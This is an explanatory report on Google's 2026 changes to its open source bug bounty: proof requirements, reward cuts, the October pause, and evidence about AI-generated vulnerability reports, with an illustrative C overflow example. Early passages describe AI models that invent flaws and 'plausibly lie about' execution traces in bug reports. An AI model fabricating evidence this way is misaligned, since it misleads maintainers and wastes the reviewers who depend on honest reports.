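In March 2026, Google's engineers wrote on the company's Bug Hunters blog that the open source program had seen a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some included explanations of how to trigger a flaw that the AI had made up. Others identified real coding mistakes, such as buffer overflows, but in unreachable code or in places where they hardly affected security, as Keverenge reports.

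Suppose the picture library from the earlier example also reads captions, using these two functions in the programming language C:

```c
/* Internal helper: copies a caption into a 32-byte space. */
void copy_caption(char *dest, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(dest, src, len);        /* no length check */
}

/* The only function that calls copy_caption. */
int read_caption(const char *src, size_t len) {
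    char caption[32];
    if (len > 32) return -1;       /* refuses long captions */
    copy_caption(caption, src, len);
    return show_caption(caption, len);
}
```

`memcpy` copies `len` bytes without checking whether they fit. If another function passed `copy_caption` a 500-byte caption and a 32-byte buffer, it would write 468 bytes past the end of the buffer, which is a real buffer overflow. But only `read_caption` calls `copy_caption`, and it returns an error for any caption longer than 32 bytes, so a 500-byte caption that an attacker put in a picture would never be copied.

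Somebody who reads only `copy_caption` will correctly report a missing length check. They can even cause a crash by writing a small program that calls `copy_caption` directly with 500 bytes, and a sanitizer would confirm that the program had misused memory. Google's *Bugs with negligible security impact* warns Android researchers about this kind of test because the crash happens only in the reporter's own program. Google wants a report without a proof of concept to show how normal operation could reach the faulty code with harmful values.

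The missing check is still worth adding, because a developer might later write a second function that calls `copy_caption` without testing the length, which would make the overflow exploitable.

The other kind of bad report might describe a nonexistent "streaming mode" in which the library loads long captions without checking them, and list the functions a caption passes through. The list may look convincing, and an engineer who doesn't know the library by heart has to search the code to be sure the mode doesn't exist. The Chrome guide warns that AIs "invent, and then plausibly lie about, execution traces", which are step-by-step accounts of how a program reaches the faulty code. It advises staff to analyze an AI report in detail only if it includes a simple proof of concept that looks workable or a believable record of the crash.

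The unreachable overflow may take even longer to dismiss. Everything the reporter wrote about `copy_caption` is true, so the engineer has to find every function that calls it and check that each one tests the length first. Only one function calls it in this example, but a helper in a large library might have dozens of callers.

### The proof Google required from March

Google responded by requiring stronger proof of memory corruption, a class of product vulnerabilities that includes buffer overflows. According to Rudra, researchers reporting bugs in the top two tiers, OT0 and OT1, now had to reproduce the bug through an existing OSS-Fuzz target or point to a patch already merged by the project's maintainers. The September 2025 rules had asked for a proof of concept that Google could build, but they let the reporter write the program that caused the crash. The direct call to `copy_caption`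 would have met that request.

With an existing fuzz target, the reporter supplies only the data and no longer chooses how to call the library, because the target is already part of the project. If the target passes whole picture files to the library, no file will make `copy_caption` overflow, because `read_caption` rejects every long caption first. The report about the streaming mode also fails, since its author has no file that causes a crash.

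A successful reproduction shows that the crash is real and gives Google's engineers an easy way to repeat it, but it doesn't prove that an attacker could steal or change anyone's data. The target itself may also have caused the crash. FuzzingBrain, a project that looks for flaws in open source software, says it relies on a crash only after checking that the target has no bugs of its own and calls the library's functions in the order the library expects.

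A reporter who has a file that crashes the software can test it easily by building the project's target and running it on that file. Finding such a file before Google does is harder, because Google's machines constantly run the same targets. OSS-Fuzz often catches a new bug within hours of the change that caused it (Google, 2017), and an outsider who finds the same bug later earns nothing. The best remaining opportunities are probably flaws that appear only when several values in a file are exactly right. Random changes rarely produce such a file, but a person or an AI model reading the code might work out the values.

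FuzzingBrain's results suggest that auditing existing OSS-Fuzz targets can still uncover vulnerabilities. In February 2026 it reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open source projects, most of them found through such audits. These projects came from open source software in general, though, so Google's flagship projects may have fewer flaws left to find this way.

The rule could also exclude real flaws in code that no fuzz target reaches. Google (2024) announced 26 vulnerabilities it had found with fuzz targets written or improved by AI, including one in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet depends on for security. Google said it could not have found them without the new targets, according to SC Media. If an outsider had found similar flaws in Google's own code in April 2026, the existing targets would not have reproduced them. Fuzz targets also tend to miss memory errors that occur only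 when two operations happen at the same time.

A reporter could write a new target, but that takes more work. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*, which offer up to $5,000 for bringing a new project into the service, require targets to be in the project's own repository and to work with its build system and sanitizers, so the maintainers would have to accept the target first. Even then, Google might not count it as "existing" if the reporter had added it to support a claim.

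A reporter without a target can offer a merged patch instead. The merge shows that a maintainer agreed to change the code, which is useful evidence that the reporter found a real problem but weaker evidence that the problem is a security flaw. The maintainers of the picture library might accept a one-line length check in `copy_caption` even though the overflow is unreachable, so that overflow could pass this test. Google would still have to decide whether the bug had any security impact.

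This route is more work for the reporter, who has to understand the code well enough to fix it, persuade the maintainers to accept the fix, and wait for them to act. It also moves some of the checking from Google's security engineers to the maintainers who review the patch. A patch in a public repository can reveal the flaw to attackers before users have a fixed version, whereas bounties normally pay researchers to keep the flaw private until then.

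The rule excluded a real flaw only if it failed both tests. That could happen if no target reached the code and either the maintainers were slow to review patches from strangers or the repair was too large for an outsider to take on.

Under the March requirement, researchers could still report product vulnerabilities in OT0 and OT1 that don't corrupt memory, such as path traversal flaws or HTML sanitizer failures, without either kind of proof. Most flaws in Angular's code, for example, would fall outside the rule because Angular is written in TypeScript, which manages memory automatically.

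### The mistaken reports of an AI ban

Some outlets reported the March change as a ban on AI. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), published on March 20, opened by saying that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to the program. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, repeated that Google "is banning" them.

In a passage that CSO Online quoted, Google wrote that it would ask for "higher-quality proof" in certain tiers, such as an OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch, to weed out poor reports. The passage doesn't forbid AI or any other tool. A researcher could have used an AI model to find an overflow and write the report, and still met the requirement by reproducing the crash through an existing fuzz target. A written explanation alone would not have been enough, even for an overflow found by hand.

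A ban would also have been hard to enforce. Chrome's guide lists signs of AI authorship, such as invented function names, references to irrelevant past vulnerabilities and heavy use of emojis, but says that no single sign is proof. It lets staff give AI-written reports lower priority than reports that look human-written and well made. However, the guide applies only to Chrome, and even there an AI-written report with a working proof of concept can still succeed.

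Google's other changes that spring also focused on evidence. When it revised its Android and Chrome bounties, it asked for reports with concrete proof, a feasible demonstration of the attack and ideally a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. In older advice, Google had called properly configured automated tools "indispensable", provided that researchers checked the results themselves.

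### The April cuts

In April, Google announced a broader change in an update to the same blog post. It stopped offering rewards or credit for product vulnerabilities and other security issues in OT2 and OT3, the standard and low-priority tiers. It also cut the top reward for a supply chain compromise in an OT2 project to $3,133.70, as Rudra reports.

| Type of report | September 2025 | After the April 2026 change |
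|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, top two tiers | Google asked for a buildable proof of concept | Existing OSS-Fuzz target or merged patch required (since March) |
| Product vulnerability, OT2 | $101 to $3,133.70 | No reward or credit |
| Other security issue, OT2 | $500 | No reward or credit |
| Product vulnerability or other security issue, OT3 | No money | No reward or credit |
| Supply chain compromise, OT2 | $1,337 to $13,337 | $500 to $3,133.70 |

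The 2025 amounts are for the old standard tier. Some projects in that tier may since have moved up to OT1, so the comparison applies only to those that ended up in OT2. Rudra cited the $500 minimum for supply chain reports in October, and Google may not have introduced it in April.

Better evidence did not exempt a report from the April change. Suppose a researcher sent Google a working attack for a path traversal flaw in a popular OT2 library. Google would typically have paid for that report in September 2025, but in May 2026 it would have earned nothing, despite being just as valid. Google continued to accept such reports until October.

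Under the 2025 rules, Google offered researchers public recognition as well as money, and for low-priority projects it ruled out only the money. After April 2026, researchers who reported a product vulnerability in one of those projects could not expect recognition either, which may matter to those hoping to build a reputation.

The maximum supply chain reward for an OT2 project also fell by more than three-quarters. Google paid $7,500 each for the compromises of Flank and Accompanist when both were standard projects. If they are now in OT2, similar findings would typically earn less than half as much.

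When a finding could fit two categories, the panel's choice between them could now decide whether it earned anything. For example, under the new amounts, a leaked password that gave write access to an OT2 project would earn nothing as an "other security issue" but at least $500 as a supply chain compromise.

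## What the October 2026 pause stopped and what it left open

On October 1, 2026, Google's bug bounty team wrote on X that it was "temporarily no longer accepting OSS VRP product vulnerability submissions". According to Rudra and Poireault, the team blamed a rise in automated submissions, said the change didn't affect supply chain reports or "any outstanding reports", and suggested other ways for researchers to earn money. Google also updated the program's rules, adding an exception for some Google Cloud repositories and promising an update in the first quarter of 2027.

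### New product reports on every tier

After the April cuts, Google still accepted reports of product vulnerabilities in OT2 and OT3 projects but no longer paid for them. In October it stopped accepting them. The updated rules do not distinguish between tiers, according to Rudra, and Markovic notes that their reward table no longer lists any amount for a product vulnerability.

Because the lower tiers had already lost their rewards, the pause itself ended payments only in OT0 and OT1.

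| Type of report | OT0 and OT1 | OT2 | OT3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product vulnerability, just before the pause | Accepted, with rewards | Accepted, no reward | Accepted, no reward |
| Product vulnerability, from October 1 | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Supply chain compromise, before and after | Up to $31,337 for flagship projects | $500 to $3,133.70 | No reward in 2025 |
| Other security issue, before and after | $1,000 for flagship projects in 2025 | No reward | No reward |

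The lost rewards typically ranged from $500 to $7,500 for flagship projects in 2025. Even researchers who have the proof of memory corruption that Google asked for in March can no longer submit it to the program.

Google's own pages were inconsistent at first. On October 7, Rudra found that the program's overview page still advertised up to $7,500 for product vulnerabilities. The updated rules still describe such flaws as "in scope for the program", in a definition that Markovic quotes, but also say that Google is "no longer accepting" them. The definition is therefore best read as describing the paused category.

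### Supply chain reports, earlier reports and other security issues

Researchers can still file supply chain reports and be paid for them, on the terms Google set in April.

"Outstanding reports" are those that researchers filed before October 1, so a flaw found before then but reported later doesn't count. Google is still processing outstanding reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). It won't necessarily pay for them. Product vulnerabilities in OT2 projects had earned nothing since April, so Google could accept a report of one filed in September without paying for it.

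The program's third category, "other security issues", includes weak passwords on outside build services. Google's announcement didn't mention it, and much of the coverage describes the program as if it had only two categories. The third category probably stayed open, since Google named the one it was closing. Any reward would be for an OT0 or OT1 project, because Google ended rewards for other projects in April.

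### The exception for Google Cloud

Google may still accept a product vulnerability in some Google Cloud repositories, but only if the flaw affects a Cloud product and the researcher reports it to the Cloud program. As of March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* generally apply to every Google Cloud offering that handles fairly sensitive user information. They exclude Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail and Docs, and direct reports about it to Google's main bounty.

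The exception for Cloud mostly preserves Google's existing practice of sending flaws closely linked to Cloud or AI products to those products' programs. Accounts of the October rules mention no such exception for AI, but a flaw that the AI program itself covers should still be eligible there, because Google paused only the open source program.

### Google's other bounties

Google encouraged researchers to "find impact across our other VRP programs and submit there instead". This probably means showing that a flaw in open source code also affects something another program covers. For example, Google says its main bounty covers web services that handle reasonably sensitive user data and are run by Google or other subsidiaries of its parent company, Alphabet.

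Suppose a Google photo service used the picture library from the earlier example to make thumbnails. An attacker might upload a malformed picture, exploit the missing size check and read other people's photos. A researcher who could show this could report it to the main bounty, even though the mistake was in open source code.

That takes more work than reporting the library's flaw. The researcher has to find out that the service uses the library, and then show that uploaded pictures reach the faulty code. They can crash a copy of the library on their own computer as often as they like, but they have to be much more careful with a service that holds other people's photos. This route may not exist for some projects, because a flaw in a tool that developers run only on their own machines may not affect any Google service.

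### The Patch Rewards Program

Google's other suggestion was the Patch Rewards Program. It now pays $100 to $15,000 for patches that have stayed in a project for a month without anyone reversing them, as Rudra reports. Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules*, as of March 2025, set these amounts:

| Type of improvement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated, and almost certain to prevent major vulnerabilities | $15,000 | $5,000 |
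| Moderately complex, with compelling security benefits | $7,500 | $1,337 |
| Modest, or with fairly speculative benefits | $2,000 | $500 |
| Very small but still worthwhile | $500 | $100 |

These tiers are unrelated to OT0 to OT3. Google lists the Tier 1 projects on GitHub, and Tier 2 consists of projects that use OSS-Fuzz. Many of these projects belong to people outside Google. A Google project in neither tier doesn't qualify, so the program can't fully replace the paused part of the bounty.

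The contributor first sends the patch to the project's maintainers and works with them until they accept it. If they merge it on October 15, the contributor can apply to Google from November 15. The deadline is the following October, because Google doesn't reward patches more than 12 months old. Each person can submit up to three patches a month, and Google prefers a few large submissions to many small ones. If the maintainers reject a patch, Google won't intervene. If accepting a patch takes the maintainers a lot of work, the panel may give them part of the reward.

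The program suits broad improvements better than individual bug fixes. Google considers patches for a single vulnerability case by case, and generally pays nothing for a one-line fix to a crash that attackers can't exploit. Google says that many vulnerabilities come from preventable coding mistakes and that it would rather eliminate them as a group.

A one-line size check for the picture library would probably earn $500 at most, and only if the library was in Tier 1 and the panel made an exception for a single bug. A contributor could instead replace all the library's raw blocks of memory with containers that track their own length. Google lists this kind of change among its examples, and the panel might pay $7,500 for it in Tier 1. But someone who is good at finding flaws may not have the time or programming skill to do it.

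### Reporting a flaw without a reward

Google's announcement didn't name another place to report product vulnerabilities for researchers who want them fixed even without payment. Since April, the open source program had accepted OT2 and OT3 reports without paying for them, but it no longer accepts these either.

Some projects have their own security contacts. Go's developers, for example, had for years asked people to email them privately about security flaws. Google's announcement covered submissions to the bounty program and did not withdraw contacts like this one, so the Go address is the obvious place to report a flaw in Go. The pause's effect is less clear for the many Google repositories whose security instructions send people to the company's central reporting form. Researchers also use that form for the bounty, and Google didn't say what its staff would do with a product vulnerability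 reported there by someone who didn't want a reward.

A researcher can also send the maintainers a patch, which Google is actively encouraging, although a public patch may give the flaw away early.

### Five reports under the new terms

Suppose a researcher finds a malformed file that crashes a parser in Go's standard library. The open source program won't accept the report, and it might well have rejected it before October too. Go normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of an array, so the file would probably cause only a crash, which affects availability but not the confidentiality or integrity of anyone's data. If the researcher showed that the file also exposed private data, the flaw would count as a product vulnerability, which the pause excludes. Either way, the researcher can still report the flaw to Go's security team. A one-line fix for a harmless crash would generally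 earn nothing from Patch Rewards.

A second researcher notices that one of Angular's workflows has printed a key for publishing packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Google counts leaked publishing credentials as a supply chain compromise, so the pause does not apply. Angular is a flagship project, so the reward could reach $31,337, although the panel would consider how much an attacker could do with the key.

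Another researcher reports a flaw in Angular's HTML sanitizer on September 30. The flaw lets through a script that the sanitizer should have removed, so it is a product vulnerability, but Google received the report before the pause. Engineers should check it, and the panel can still reward it, even if it doesn't decide until November. Google would not have accepted the same report two days later.

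The fourth flaw is in a GoogleCloudPlatform repository, in a tool that a Google Cloud service uses to copy customers' databases. An attacker can exploit it to read another customer's records. The researcher should send it to the Cloud program, because it affects a Cloud product and exposes sensitive data, which makes it a strong candidate for the Cloud exception. If the same mistake appeared only in a sample application, which customers copy and run themselves, it would be much harder to argue that it affected a Cloud product. The open source program would not accept it either, because Google lists insecure sample code as an example of a product vulnerability.

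The last researcher finds a path traversal flaw in a library that volunteers maintain and shows that it works against a Google project. The volunteers release a fix on September 10. Because of the 30-day wait for flaws in dependencies, the researcher cannot file until October 10, when the program is already closed to product vulnerabilities. Google did not announce an exception for researchers who were still in the required waiting period. The report would still be eligible if the researcher could show that the flaw let an attacker tamper with the packages Google publishes, because that would be a supply chain compromise.

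### The promised update and mistakes in the coverage

Google has not set a date for accepting product vulnerabilities again. It said it would "continue to reformat and work on this aspect" of the program and committed only to an update between January and March 2027. Google could then reopen the category, perhaps with new conditions, or extend the pause. As of early December 2026, the October terms still appeared to be in force.

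Several outlets wrongly reported a fixed end date or said Google had closed the whole program. Poireault opened by saying Google had suspended its open source bounty "until 2027", but later explained that supply chain reports were unaffected. BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*, a short summary of a TechRadar article, made both mistakes. It also mentioned the update expected in early 2027, which may be the source of the end date.

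Markovic reported the terms accurately, but the headline said Google had frozen the bounty. Keverenge correctly described the pause as affecting part of the program.

TechSpot made two other errors. It wrote that Google was pausing "monetary rewards", which suggests that researchers could still submit product vulnerabilities without payment. It also said that reports about "particularly dangerous flaws" were exempt. Google exempted supply chain reports, which often describe very dangerous flaws, but it made no exception for severity. The program will still accept a report of a fairly minor supply chain problem in an OT2 project, but not a new report of a critical memory corruption flaw in Go.

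## What Google said about automated reports, and what the figures show

Google explained the pause in a single sentence, which Poireault quotes. It blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions" and said that "the vast majority" of them were not valid. Google published no count of reports before or after the rise and no percentage of valid ones. It also didn't define "automated" or explain how its staff recognized an automated report.

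Google called most of the automated submissions invalid, but it didn't say how many of the program's reports were automated, so its statement doesn't show that most reports overall were invalid. Suppose 100 reports arrive in a month, 40 of them automated, and 36 of those 40 are invalid. Google's statement would be true of that month even if nearly all of the other 60 reports described real flaws.

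### "Automated" and "AI-generated"

In March, Google's engineers complained about AI-generated reports. In October, Google wrote "automated" instead, although Markovic and Poireault both put AI in their headlines. The two terms overlap but aren't the same. An old-fashioned scanner that fills in a report template is automated but doesn't use a language model. If a researcher uses an AI model to look for flaws, then tests the most promising one by hand and writes the report personally, few people would call that report automated. Google probably had AI mainly in mind, since it was describing the same program as in March, but its wording also covers scanners.

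How Google identified the automated reports also matters. If staff looked for telltale mistakes, such as invented function names, they would have labeled the bad AI reports as automated and mistaken the good ones for human work. Most "automated" reports would then be invalid simply because of how staff had sorted them.

Some other bounties ask researchers whether they used AI. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, began doing so in late November 2025. According to its report *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share who said they had used AI rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by spring. The company pays the same either way, so researchers had little reason to lie. It also publishes monthly totals, such as 1,718 submissions in March (Wordfence, 2026). The 66% includes any help from AI, however slight, so it doesn't show how many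 reports were automated in Google's sense.

HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organizations, has built tools to detect reports that break its quality rules. Under those rules, researchers are responsible for a report whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft, according to HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave*. A program with such rules can reject a bad report without determining who or what wrote it.

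### How unusual it is for most reports to be invalid

Most reports to Google were already invalid before the surge. By November 2025, Google had put the share at about 90% in its guides for researchers, and it complained on the same page that the volume of submissions made valid, serious reports harder to spot.

That weakens the validity claim as an explanation for the pause. If Google received 100 reports a month, about 90 would be invalid and 10 valid. If it received 1,000 of the same quality, about 900 would be invalid and 100 valid. The work would grow tenfold, but the invalid share would stay the same.

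However, the 90% figure comes from Google's general reporting form, and the open source program seems to have received a much higher share of valid reports. In 2025 it rewarded 62 of its 192 reports, or 32%. The 90% counts reports that hardly mattered to security, while the 32% counts reports that earned money. Allowing for valid reports that went unpaid, probably at least a third of the open source program's reports were valid, compared with about a tenth for the general form.

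Some of that gap may reflect who submits the reports. Anyone can point a scanner at a website and send Google the output, but finding a flaw in a library usually meant reading code, at least before AI models could do it. The total of 192 may also leave out reports that staff dismissed before assigning them to a program. But if the figures are roughly comparable, and if most of the open source program's reports were invalid by October 2026, their quality had fallen a long way in nine months, a decline that the 90% baseline would hide.

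Two other companies with their own bug bounties describe something similar. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, from the security company Sophos, says that invalid reports had always outnumbered valid ones there and that AI made the problem dramatically worse. GitHub's *Raising the bar* reports growth in legitimate submissions and a sharp increase in ones that show no real security impact.

Google's claim is harder to interpret because Google didn't say whether "not valid" includes duplicates, which are accurate reports of flaws it already knew about. The Chrome team's automated triage system removes duplicates as well as spam in a step called "Filtering out the noise", according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). If 20 people run the same AI model on the same library, they may well find the same buffer overflow. A program that counted duplicates as invalid would then reject 19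 of the 20 reports and record a failure rate of 95%, even though every report was correct.

Outsiders can't easily check Google's decisions either. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, describes sending 95 reports to the Android and devices program in about a year, nearly all with a working proof of concept, and earning $250 in total. Li-Yates checked each closed report against the code in Google's current phone software and found that Google had since fixed eight flaws it had closed as duplicates or as not vulnerabilities. A later fix doesn't prove that a duplicate label was wrong, because Google would also fix a flaw that somebody else had reported first. It casts more doubt on a finding that no vulnerability existed. This is one unhappy researcher's account of a different program, so it can't be used to estimate how often Google misjudges reports, but it is a reason not to assume that every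 report Google counts as invalid is false.

### How fast reports grew elsewhere

Google's claim that submissions rose is easier to believe because other programs reported large increases at about the same time. The Chrome team wrote that "by March" it had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Reports were therefore arriving at more than four times the 2025 average rate if the team meant the first three months of 2026 together, or more than 12 times if it meant March alone. The team didn't publish the counts, but the increase led Chrome to revise what it asked researchers to send.

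Rice writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. Roughly 25% were valid, about the same share as before. These figures imply that valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700 a month and invalid ones from about 20,000 to 35,200.

The valid reports on HackerOne also became more serious. Rice, the company's co-founder, says 32% of valid findings were critical or high-severity, up from between 26% and 28%. That works out to about 3,800 serious flaws in March 2026, roughly double the number a year earlier. HackerOne earns money from handling vulnerability reports, so it has an interest in presenting them as valuable. Still, its figures are more useful than Google's statement because they include both the total number of reports and the share that were valid.

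Another bounty platform, Bugcrowd, had a much worse experience, reporting that its queues grew by more than 334% over three weeks in March 2026. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* attributes the growth "almost entirely" to low-quality submissions, with thin evidence and no real checking.

The 334% figure measures growth in the queue of reports still waiting for attention, which can grow much faster than submissions do. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* instead reported that submissions had more than quadrupled. Suppose a platform receives and checks 1,000 reports a week and has 500 waiting. If submissions rise by 56%, to 1,560 a week, and staff can't work any faster, the queue grows by 560 a week. After three weeks it has reached 2,180, an increase of 336%.

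None of these figures comes from the open source program, which received very few reports to begin with. Chrome's staff historically needed from 5 minutes to 30 or more to triage a report. At 30 minutes each, the open source program's 192 reports in 2025 would have taken 96 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one engineer's time. Ten times as many would have taken 960 hours, or about half a year of one engineer's time. That would be a nuisance for a company of Google's size, but it is hard to see why it would force a pause.

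So a tenfold rise in reports that each took half an hour to check probably doesn't fully explain the pause. The number of reports may have risen much more than that, or each may have taken far longer to check, as a convincing report of an unreachable overflow would. The burden may also have fallen on each project's developers, who have other work to do. Markovic writes that bad reports had overwhelmed maintainers as well as Google's reviewers.

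### Whether valid findings overwhelmed Google too

Google's explanation concerns bad reports. Another possible explanation, which could also be true, is that AI was finding real flaws faster than Google could deal with them. Both kinds of report take up triage time, but valid ones also need somebody to write, test and release a fix.

GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, gave the bluntest version of the rival explanation. It said that AI discoveries from inside and outside Google had left the company "completely overwhelmed", and that the volume was affecting how Google handled Android fixes and adapted them for older versions, as Keverenge reports. GrapheneOS depends on Google's fixes, so it would notice delays, but it cannot see Google's internal workload. It also had a grievance against Google, which it had accused in September of negligence over certain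 patches, according to *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* (Rudra, 2026).

Android's security updates give the claim some support. Google patched 25 vulnerabilities in October (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and more than 200 in November (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The increase is consistent with a large backlog of real flaws. But the updates count flaws when Google releases the fixes, so they don't show when people found them, and two months are too few to establish a trend.

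The best evidence from inside Google comes from Project Zero, its team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. If "several" means three and "a few" means four, that is nearly 40 times as many. Project Zero reports only flaws with substantial severity and a demonstrated impact, so the increase consists of real flaws. These valid findings alone strained the parts of the team's disclosure policy that required negotiation with software makers, which Silvanovich describes as "quickly becoming unmanageable".

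Other teams at Google were also finding many flaws. Keverenge mentions PageBreak, an AI agent that has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in Google's web applications. Chrome's team built a system around Google's Gemini models that found flaws including one, more than 13 years old, that could let an attacker read files on the user's computer. Chrome releases 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. They averaged 536 security fixes each, up from fewer than 47 per release before.

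Chrome's experience also suggests that real flaws need not overwhelm Google. The Chrome team used AI to propose fixes for most vulnerabilities and to automate much of the triage, and it released the fixes. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) attributes the growing number of security bugs to AI models that are "increasingly good" at finding them, and presents this as good news for users. However, Chrome has a large security team, and the open source program covers many small projects without one.

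Perfetto shows in more detail what happened at one of Google's smaller open source projects. It includes a library that reads recordings of how software performed. In *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning*, its maintainer describes 21 reports from a central Google team that scans the company's code with AI. Of these, 17 described real problems and four were not worth acting on. Ten of the real ones were missing bounds checks, the same kind of mistake as in the invented picture library. Google had fuzzed this code for years, but the remaining bugs needed inputs so precise that a fuzzer was unlikely to produce them.

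That averages about two reports a week for one library. The whole open source bounty received fewer than four a week in 2025. If Google was scanning many of its projects at a similar rate, its own staff were probably sending maintainers far more reports of real flaws than outside researchers ever had.

Yet the maintainer was not overwhelmed. Most fixes were simple, a coding agent could draft one in about ten minutes, and the pace soon slowed. The maintainer says this was manageable because maintaining the library is a paid job, somebody else did the scanning, and a person had apparently filtered out the obvious noise first. Bounty reports lack that filtering. About 81% of the scanner's reports were real, compared with perhaps 10% through Google's general form, so the use of AI cannot by itself explain why the bounty's automated reports were so bad. How reports were handled before they reached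 the maintainer evidently mattered a great deal.

AI reports also became much more credible outside Google in a short time. In May 2025, curl's Daniel Stenberg said he had "still not seen a single valid security report done with AI help" (Willison, 2025). A year later, Perfetto's maintainer cited developers of both curl and the Linux kernel who had noticed a sharp improvement. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, according to LWN's *Firefox*. On September 30, the day before the pause, SecurityWeek reported Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

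The public catalog of known vulnerabilities shows the same change on a larger scale. Each entry, called a CVE, describes one flaw. The research group Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries from 21 major software makers and open source projects, including Google. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the most in any month was about 490. The count was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Across all publishers, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 7,748 such entries in September, the last month before the pause. That is nearly five times as many as in September 2025.

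Epoch AI cautions that part of the increase may come from more people looking for bugs, and that the dates record publication, not discovery. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* individually tested the 100 organizations that publish the most CVEs and found that only 24 had measurably sped up over the previous 18 months. People decide what goes into the catalog and when, so its faster growth may partly reflect busier publishers. The two results are compatible, since a minority of prolific publishers can drive up the total. The overall count is therefore weak evidence about any one company, and the Chrome and Project Zero figures are better evidence about Google.

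The evidence makes it very likely that Google as a whole was dealing with far more real flaws in 2026 than in 2025. It doesn't show that many of them arrived through the open source program. The April cuts, which applied even to well-documented reports, weakly suggest that many did, or at least that Google wanted fewer valid but less important reports. But Google might have made the cuts just to remove the incentive for mass submissions.

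### The figures that would settle the question

Google's sentence fits both explanations. The two right-hand columns of this table are invented, on the assumption that reports to the open source program had increased tenfold by September 2026.

| | 2025 average | If nearly all the new reports were bad | If many were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a month | 16 | 160 | 160 |
| Valid reports | About 5 (rewarded) | 6 | 25 |
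| Invalid share | About 69% | 96% | 84% |

The vast majority of reports are invalid in both invented cases, but Google's developers have about as many flaws to fix as before in one case and five times as many in the other.

Google could distinguish these cases by publishing the number of product vulnerability reports it received each month from January 2025 to September 2026, sorted into new and valid flaws, duplicates, real mistakes with no security impact, and false claims. If new, valid flaws stayed near five a month while false claims rose sharply, Google's explanation would be enough on its own. If new, valid flaws multiplied, the rival explanation would be much stronger. A large rise in duplicates would suggest that outsiders were using AI to find real flaws, but ones that Google or other researchers had already found.

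Two more figures would show where the work piled up: how long reports waited for an engineer to check them, and how many confirmed flaws were waiting for a fix. Long waits for a check, with few confirmed flaws left to fix, would point to bad reports. A growing backlog of confirmed flaws would mean Google was short of people to fix them, which could also explain why it now encourages researchers to send patches.

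Testing the claim about automation would also require Google to explain how it identified automated reports and to publish the share of valid reports among both automated and other submissions. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* pointed to an extended version with details of individual programs, including open source, so a similar review of 2026 could include some of this. A single annual total would not be enough, because it would combine nine months when Google accepted product vulnerability reports with three months when it refused them.

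## The arguments for and against the pause

Google has given only a brief reason for the pause, so most of the argument for it has to come from inference. A fair reconstruction has five premises:

1. Reviewers have too little time. Google said roughly this in March, when it presented its new proof requirement as a way to let triage teams "focus on the most critical threats", in words that CSO Online quoted.
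2. Most reports waste that time. Google said in October that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid.
3. Rewards attract the bad reports. Google didn't say this, but it would help explain why the April changes cut payments.
4. Milder filters were not enough. This is also an inference, from the fact that Google tried tighter rules in March and April first.
5. Somebody will find or fix the lost flaws another way. Google implied part of this by directing researchers to its other bounties and the Patch Rewards Program. It didn't say that its own tools would find the rest.

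### Whether reviewers are short of time

Google paid outside researchers $17.1 million in 2025, so it can afford more reviewers for a program that received 192 reports that year. A defender of the pause can reply that few people know a particular library well enough to judge a flaw and fix it, and that Google can't hire them quickly.

According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), every report sent to curl took three or four members of its security team between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and curl had just received eight in a week.

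The Internet Bug Bounty offers better evidence that people are the bottleneck. This crowdfunded program, run by HackerOne, rewarded flaws in open source projects only after the maintainers had confirmed and fixed them, so invented reports earned nothing, though they could still waste maintainers' time. The program nevertheless stopped taking submissions on March 27, 2026. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI was speeding up discovery and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". The program had given 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, a split that makes more sense when finding flaws is harder than fixing them.

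Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside a browser, lost its bug bounty rewards as a result. According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, its volunteers had no budget to replace the money but kept accepting reports without paying for them.

Google is in a much better position than Node.js. It pays its engineers and could assign more of them to triage if it thought the reports were worth the effort. The developers of a small Google library may well lack the capacity to triage reports, but for the company as a whole, the shortage reflects its priorities.

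### What each valid finding costs

When most reports are bad, reviewers have to get through many of them to reach a good one. The average time they spend for each valid finding is:

review hours per valid finding = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are valid

The table assumes that every report takes two hours to check, an invented figure. The 32% is the share of open source reports that Google rewarded in 2025. Curl confirmed about 15% of the reports it received before 2025 and about 5% during 2025.

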